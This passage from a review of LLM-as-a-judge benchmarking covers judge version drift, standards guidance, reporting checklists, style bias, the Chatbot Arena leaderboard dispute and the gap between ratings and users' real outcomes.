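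Related models adjust for the judge. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends models that estimate each judge's severity along with the quality of the answers. It also warns against treating grades as equally spaced, because the difference in quality between grades 1 and 2 may not equal the difference between 4 and 5. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats reworded versions of a judge prompt like exam questions and estimates an answer's quality from its grades under all of them.

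These methods can only connect scores that have something in common. MT-Bench and HealthBench have different questions, criteria and judges, so their scores can be connected only through assistants tested on both. Doing so assumes that the two benchmarks measure the same quality, which would be false if an assistant wrote good poems but gave poor medical advice.

### Why old and new scores cannot be compared

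A win rate depends on the baseline, so GPT-4's fell sharply when AlpacaEval adopted a stronger one. In principle, the Bradley-Terry formula can convert one win rate into another. Suppose a model beats the old baseline 80% of the time and the new baseline beats the old one 90% of the time. The model is then 1.39 stronger than the old baseline and the new baseline is 2.20 stronger, so the model should beat the new one

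1 / (1 + e^(2.20 − 1.39)) = 31% of the time

This assumes that the judge's preferences are consistent, but Xu and colleagues found that those of AlpacaEval's judge are not always so. It also assumes that the judge and prompt stay the same, but AlpacaEval changed both when it changed the baseline.

Changing only the judge can also reorder the answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The table shows the change in average score, in standard deviations, and how much of the top 30% changed. Scoring the proposals twice with the same version also changes the top 30%, so the last column shows how much further change the new version added.

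| Judges | Change in average score | Top 30% that changed | Added by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma's average score barely changed, and the difference could be due to chance. But the new version gave lower scores than the old one to the weakest proposals and higher scores to the strongest. A single correction to all the scores could not undo this. For Qwen and Gemma, a linear conversion from old scores to new ones accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

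Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different, specific explanation for each. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variety in scores, and the problem did not occur when the same judge graded code reviews. A judge that works on one benchmark may therefore fail on another.

Zhang and Yang recommend a check of about 200 gradings before a team adopts a new judge. The old and new judges both grade a fixed set of texts of known quality. If more than half of the new judge's scores are identical, the team should not use it for that task. If the ranking of the texts has changed by more than repeated runs would explain, the team should regrade everything. Converting scores between the two judges is suitable only if the scores have moved up or down and the ranking is intact.

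When Zhang and Yang tested this advice, GPT-5.5 graded more strictly than GPT-5.4, and the two models disagreed on whether 33% of the proposals met the acceptance threshold. Converting the scores reduced the disagreement to 19%. Zhang and Yang set their thresholds after seeing much of their data, and their texts were mainly research proposals, so a chat benchmark would need its own check.

Replacing a judge model with a larger or newer one does not always improve accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four successive releases of MiniMax on four sets of human labels. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up clearly improved accuracy on two of the sets. No other single step in either series produced a statistically reliable gain.

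Scores can also change even when the judge's name stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that a company can update a hosted judge without notice, so a fall in an assistant's score may come from the judge. It proposes having the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of human-labelled answers. Because the answers stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the judge. Norman and colleagues call for long-term studies of this, because companies also change how they run their models without changing the version number.

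When a company retires a judge model, nobody can test a new assistant under the old conditions. A team can have a new judge grade the old and new assistants' answers together if it kept the old ones. If it kept only the scores, it would have to generate the old answers again, which is impossible if the old assistants are no longer available.

### Is there an official standard?

Several public bodies have published guidance, but none of the documents described here requires benchmarks to use a particular rubric, scale or judge. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing and running automated benchmarks, and for analysing and reporting the results. The draft says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

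The international network published its guidance in July, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute. Under the guidance, evaluators should use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for all the models they compare, and should compare the judges' grades with human grades on a representative sample. This would make scores comparable within one evaluation, but not between two evaluators who followed the advice with different rubrics.

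The guidance defines a rubric as a set of scoring levels, developed with experts in the field, with explicit criteria for each level. MT-Bench's list of six factors would not meet this definition, but BiGGen Bench's descriptions of each score come much closer.

According to the same document, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that evaluations are valid and reproducible. The code is voluntary, and these requirements do not specify which grading criteria to use.

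NIST's other work also allows for different rubrics. In 2025, NIST published an outline for a possible standard on AI testing. The standard would fit with those of the international bodies ISO and IEC and help people design tests for particular systems. A further draft, from August 2026, helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on the same tests for every use, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Separate evaluations make sense when a hospital and a bank need different things from an assistant, but they make a common rubric less likely.

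### What a report should state

Without a common procedure, readers need to know which one produced a score. The international network asks evaluators to keep full records, including the judge's replies, and Yang and colleagues list the minimum that a report on LLM judges should contain. Together with the problems above, their advice suggests that a report should state:

- the version of the benchmark, the number of questions, and any that the evaluators left out;
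- the full judge prompt and rubric, including points and weights, and whether the judge graded criteria together or separately;
- the exact version of the judge, the company that ran it, the date and the settings;
- the baseline model, if there is one, and the source of any reference answers;
- the order of the answers, and the treatment of ties and of verdicts that changed after a swap;
- the formula for the final score, with any correction for length or style;
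- the number of replies that the software could not read, and what it did with them;
- the judge's agreement with people on similar questions, corrected for chance;
- the uncertainty in the scores, and, for a panel, how often the judges make the same mistakes.

Unreadable replies can change a result. In one of Yang and colleagues' own experiments, pairs of judges debated which answer was better, and accuracy seemed to rise by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. But if the software could not read a verdict in the first round, it recorded a vote for answer A. The team had not saved the replies or counted these cases, so it could not tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

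## What do the scores say about what users wanted?

A benchmark score can reflect at least four things about an answer: whether it followed the literal request, whether it served the purpose behind the request, whether a person liked it when they read it, and whether it helped that person later. The same answer is often, but not always, best in all four ways.

One of AlpacaFarm's 805 requests reads "I'm trying to teach myself to have nicer handwriting. Can you help?" Suppose three assistants reply. The first gives a single tip, to write more slowly and keep the small letters the same height, which meets the request as worded. The second asks whether the user prints or joins the letters, and what looks wrong with the result. This may serve the user's purpose best, because the right advice depends on the answers. The third writes a full guide covering grip, posture, paper and a month of exercises.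 A reader comparing the three would probably pick the guide, which looks the most complete. But the tip is easy to remember, and the user might give up the guide's exercises after two days, so the guide may not improve their handwriting the most.

AlpacaFarm's requests have no follow-ups, so when an assistant asks a clarifying question, the judge never sees the advice it could have given after the user replied. The benchmark therefore favours assistants that guess what the user meant.

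Training on preferences can also change how much an assistant says. When Dubois and colleagues asked for the five most common causes of stress, their starting model named work, money, relationships, health and family in one sentence. After PPO training, the model wrote a numbered list and explained each cause. Both answers did what was asked, and only the user would know whether the explanations were welcome.

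### Whose judgement counts?

Three questions help show which of the four a benchmark measures: who wrote the requests, whose judgement the designers treated as correct, and what those people had to decide.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the requests | Whose judgement is the standard | What they decided | What the score mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | The researchers | 58 people, mostly graduate students | Which assistant follows the instructions and answers better | Other people's preference on reading |
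| AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval | People and GPT-4, for five older test sets | Crowdworkers | Which answer they prefer | Other people's preference on reading |
| PandaLM | Researchers, for an older test set | Three hired annotators | Which answer is better on six criteria | The criteria, as other people apply them |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | The same visitors | Which answer is better | The user's own preference on reading |
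| Arena-Hard | Visitors to Chatbot Arena | Arena's voters, through the ranking | Which answer is better | A judge's preference, checked against voters' ranking |
| WildBench | Chatbot users | Arena's voters, through the ranking | Which answer is better | A judge's preference, guided by a checklist |
| HealthBench | Language models and people probing for weaknesses | Physicians | What a good reply should contain | Experts' view of what the user needs |

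In most of these benchmarks, the grader is not the person who made the request. Graders judged a travel blog post for MT-Bench and handwriting advice for AlpacaFarm without needing either themselves. They could check whether an answer followed the instruction, but they had to imagine why the user wanted it. AlpacaFarm's qualification test for crowdworkers used only questions on which most of the team's five student members agreed. The test probably removed careless workers, but it may also have removed careful ones whose tastes differed from the students'.

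Chatbot Arena is the exception, since its visitors vote on answers to their own requests. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 of these votes. GPT-4 agreed with the voters in 87% of cases when ties were excluded, and in 64% when ties and inconsistent verdicts were included. These rates were almost the same as on MT-Bench, where the human judges hadn't asked the questions themselves. The sample included some very weak models, which made many of the comparisons easy.

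Even the person who asked is a limited judge. A user who asks about a drug interaction knows why they are asking but may not notice a wrong answer, while a physician would notice the mistake but has to guess what the user is worried about. HealthBench relies on physicians' knowledge and comes closest to measuring whether an answer later benefits the user, but its conversations have no real patients whose health anyone could follow. Tests such as LLMBar, which reward the answer that follows the instruction over a more polished one, come closest to measuring whether an answer does what the user literally asked.

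### Do judges reward style more than substance?

If a score reflects what people like when they read an answer, it may be a poor measure of whether the answer is true or safe. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They first compared the Arena-Hard scores of eight leading models with the models' results on HELM and LiveBench, two collections of questions with known answers.

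| Pair of benchmarks | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| HELM and LiveBench | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena and HELM | 0.68 |
| Chatbot Arena and LiveBench | 0.65 |
| Arena-Hard and LiveBench | 0.51 |
| Arena-Hard and HELM | 0.40 |

Arena-Hard has low correlations with the two knowledge-based collections, but so does Chatbot Arena, where people vote. The low correlations therefore seem to come more from the difference between what people prefer and what such tests measure than from the use of an LLM judge. With only eight models, the difference between 0.40 and 0.68 could also be due to chance.

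The researchers then had judges give separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, along with an overall verdict. Across the tested models, the style score correlated almost perfectly with the overall score (0.999, averaged over four judges), compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. Style may have decided the overall verdict, but a correlation cannot show which score influenced which. The judges may instead have formed a general impression and chosen matching scores, as the 2025 study *When Judgment Becomes Noise* later suggested.

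Feuer and colleagues tested this more directly by altering all of their top-performing model's answers, one kind of change at a time. Making the wording repetitive lowered the model's score by 8%, and changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

Most users would surely rather have a sarcastic answer than a false one, so the penalties look badly out of proportion. However, the judge in this test, GPT-4o-mini, may have missed many of the false facts. A judge that misses errors needs more knowledge or a reference answer, but one that notices them and gives them too little weight needs different instructions. The best judges of 2026 are much better at spotting wrong answers, as their JudgeBench scores show, so the 13% figure probably does not apply to them. The researchers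 warn against assuming that all benchmarks with LLM judges have the same biases.

They also combined 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety into a benchmark called SOS-Bench, and used it to check what training on preferences changed. The table shows results for a version of Llama 3 8B before and after such training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 18.0 | 40.8 |
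| World knowledge | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| Instruction following | 36.6 | 38.5 |
| Safety | 43.9 | 48.9 |

The Arena-Hard score more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. Safety improved, and the change in instruction following was within the margin of error. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have greatly overestimated the improvement on the other measures, although users may have preferred the new answers.

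### Chatbot Arena as a standard

The Arena-Hard and WildBench papers both cite agreement with Chatbot Arena as evidence that their scores are valid, so any fault in Arena's ranking weakens that evidence. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million votes and argued that Arena had favoured a few large companies. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

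"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticises private testing. Companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Each version's score includes some luck, so the highest of 27 scores tends to overstate that version's quality.

The size of this effect is disputed. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions adds about 100 points according to the summary, but testing twenty adds about 50 according to the text. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive. On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and an 11-point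 lead means just under 52%.

Singh and colleagues also entered the same Cohere model twice. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replies that the confidence intervals overlap. But a company that is allowed to publish the higher of two such scores benefits from this random variation, at least until more votes come in.

New votes remove the luck from a published score, but they don't change which version the company chose. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and picking the higher scorer means picking the version voters seem to like better. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is a fair reply if "best" means the model whose answers people prefer on reading, but it is less convincing if the preferred version is less accurate, or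 pleases Arena's visitors more than other users.

The dispute also covers access to data. According to the paper, Google and OpenAI had received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data, and 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. To test the effect of this data, the researchers trained versions of a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and a fixed set of questions, so no definite conclusion about human votes can be drawn from the result. But the result suggests that a developer can double a model's Arena-Hard score by training on similar requests, which is a serious problem for that benchmark.

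LMArena denies giving anyone preferential treatment. It says its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere in 2025. In response to the criticism, it promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

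### What a majority verdict loses

Suppose 100 people send the handwriting request, and 60 of them want a full guide while 40 want a short tip. A test set that records the majority preference marks the guide as correct. An assistant that always writes the guide matches the label every time, although it disappoints 40 people. An assistant that knew what each person wanted and provided it would please all 100 but match the label only 60 times.

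The Bradley-Terry ranking loses the same information. If half the voters always prefer long answers and the other half short ones, a model that writes long answers and a model that writes short ones will each win half of their comparisons with each other. The ranking then gives them equal strengths, as it would if voters couldn't tell them apart.

Human verdicts on MT-Bench and HealthBench showed that such disagreement is common. PandaLM removed disputed pairs, which probably excluded some of the requests where users want different things.

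LLM judges are also least consistent on questions where taste matters most, and their verdicts on these may depend more on the order of the answers than on anyone's taste. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict on 86% of mathematics and coding questions, 42% of writing questions and 36% of questions about the humanities and social sciences.

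Interviews with users show how specific their wishes can be. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, gave 21 computer scientists a research assistant that adapts its reports to the papers each person has chosen. Some wanted code in their reports and others wanted formulas. The assistant also highlighted the passages it had tailored to the user. One participant wanted whole sections highlighted, while another wanted only the key numbers. A general criterion such as "well presented" could not fit both preferences.

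### Can judges predict whether users are satisfied?

Balepur and colleagues first evaluated their assistant in the usual way, with simulated users and an LLM judge. Before writing a report, the assistant proposes actions, such as adding a section on a particular topic. When shown a simulated user's profile, the judge chose the personalised proposals over generic ones more than 91% of the time. In an early trial with only five real users, people liked the two kinds about equally. The judge mainly had to recognise which proposals fitted the profile, which is easier than predicting whether the user would want them.

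The 21 interviews then produced 1,044 verdicts on the assistant's work, 73% of them favourable. The researchers identified nine common faults that their automatic measures had missed. For example, the assistant overstated what a user's papers showed about that user, or proposed actions that narrowed the report too much.

They next tested whether four LLM judges could predict the users' verdicts. Each judge saw the same material as the user, along with a definition of the possible fault and six worked examples. For every output a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so a program that always answered "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. No judge did significantly better than that. The judges might improve with other prompts or training, and the study covers only one tool and one profession. Still, the judges had far more information about each user than MT-Bench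 or AlpacaEval provides.

Many research tools ask follow-up questions before they start. The users surveyed in the study disliked this because they had to explain their needs again each time, and they found it easier to choose from a list of proposed actions. For the unclear handwriting request, an assistant could offer a choice between a quick tip and a practice plan, which would let the user show their purpose with less effort than answering an open question.

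Other evidence on satisfaction is weaker. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, a 2025 study of healthcare chatbots, two LLM judges gave nearly everything high marks. Their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with human annotators' scores. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed chatbot users, mostly recruited from technology forums, and found no significant difference in satisfaction between Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. They did not directly compare these ratings with benchmark scores. Ratings of a product also depend on more than its answers. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher out of 5 than people who had come from a competitor.

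### Satisfied users whose task failed

Satisfaction also differs from later benefit. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) studied customer service agents for shops and airlines, where a program can check whether the agent made the right changes in the company's database. A language model played the customer. Three people then rated 150 of the conversations without knowing whether the task had succeeded.

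Of the conversations rated as satisfying (at least 5 out of 7), 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating did not predict success. One conversation scored 4.6 out of 7 even though a length limit had stopped the agent in the middle of its task. A real customer might also be satisfied with such a conversation and discover days later that the refund had not arrived.

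Two LLM judges predicted the human ratings with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83, which would make them excellent judges by the usual test of agreement with people. But those ratings were useless for telling whether customers got what they came for. The customers were not real, and the ratings came from third parties, so the exact figures may not carry over to actual users. The result was similar in a separate set of mathematics tutoring sessions, where 38.7% of the conversations that people had rated at least 8 out of 10 were incorrect.

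A judge with better evidence did much better. Bodhwani and colleagues showed it the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and told it to prioritise company policy and whether the agent had resolved the problem. Only 20.0% of the conversations it approved had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations in that set. An LLM judge can therefore come closer to measuring later benefit if it is told to and can see what happened.

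### When is a rough proxy good enough?

A score that measures the wrong thing can still rank models correctly if its errors affect them all equally. The ranking may be wrong if one developer has trained a model to sound helpful and another hasn't.

AlpacaFarm's ranking of training methods closely matched the one based on human labels, and its requests gave similar results to real queries. Its best defence is that a researcher choosing between PPO and expert iteration may not need to know what the person with the bad handwriting wanted, as long as misreadings of that request affect both methods equally. But the human labels also recorded which responses people preferred when they read them, so the match doesn't show whether the responses later helped anyone.

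Bodhwani and colleagues tested the defence against actual success. Across 25 agents, built from 14 models at different settings, the better-informed judge's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by completed tasks. When two agents' success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, the judge preferred the worse one less than 1% of the time. When the gap was smaller, it preferred the worse one 31% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. More than half of the pairs among the better agents had a gap this small, and developers usually have to choose between agents this close.

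The defence is also weaker once developers train models to raise the score, because the errors are then no longer equal. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend checking a judge against verified outcomes before relying on it, using it only for differences at least as large as those it has been shown to detect, and repeating the check whenever the setup changes. A database can supply these outcomes for customer service, but someone checking help with handwriting would have to ask the user for a new sample a month later.
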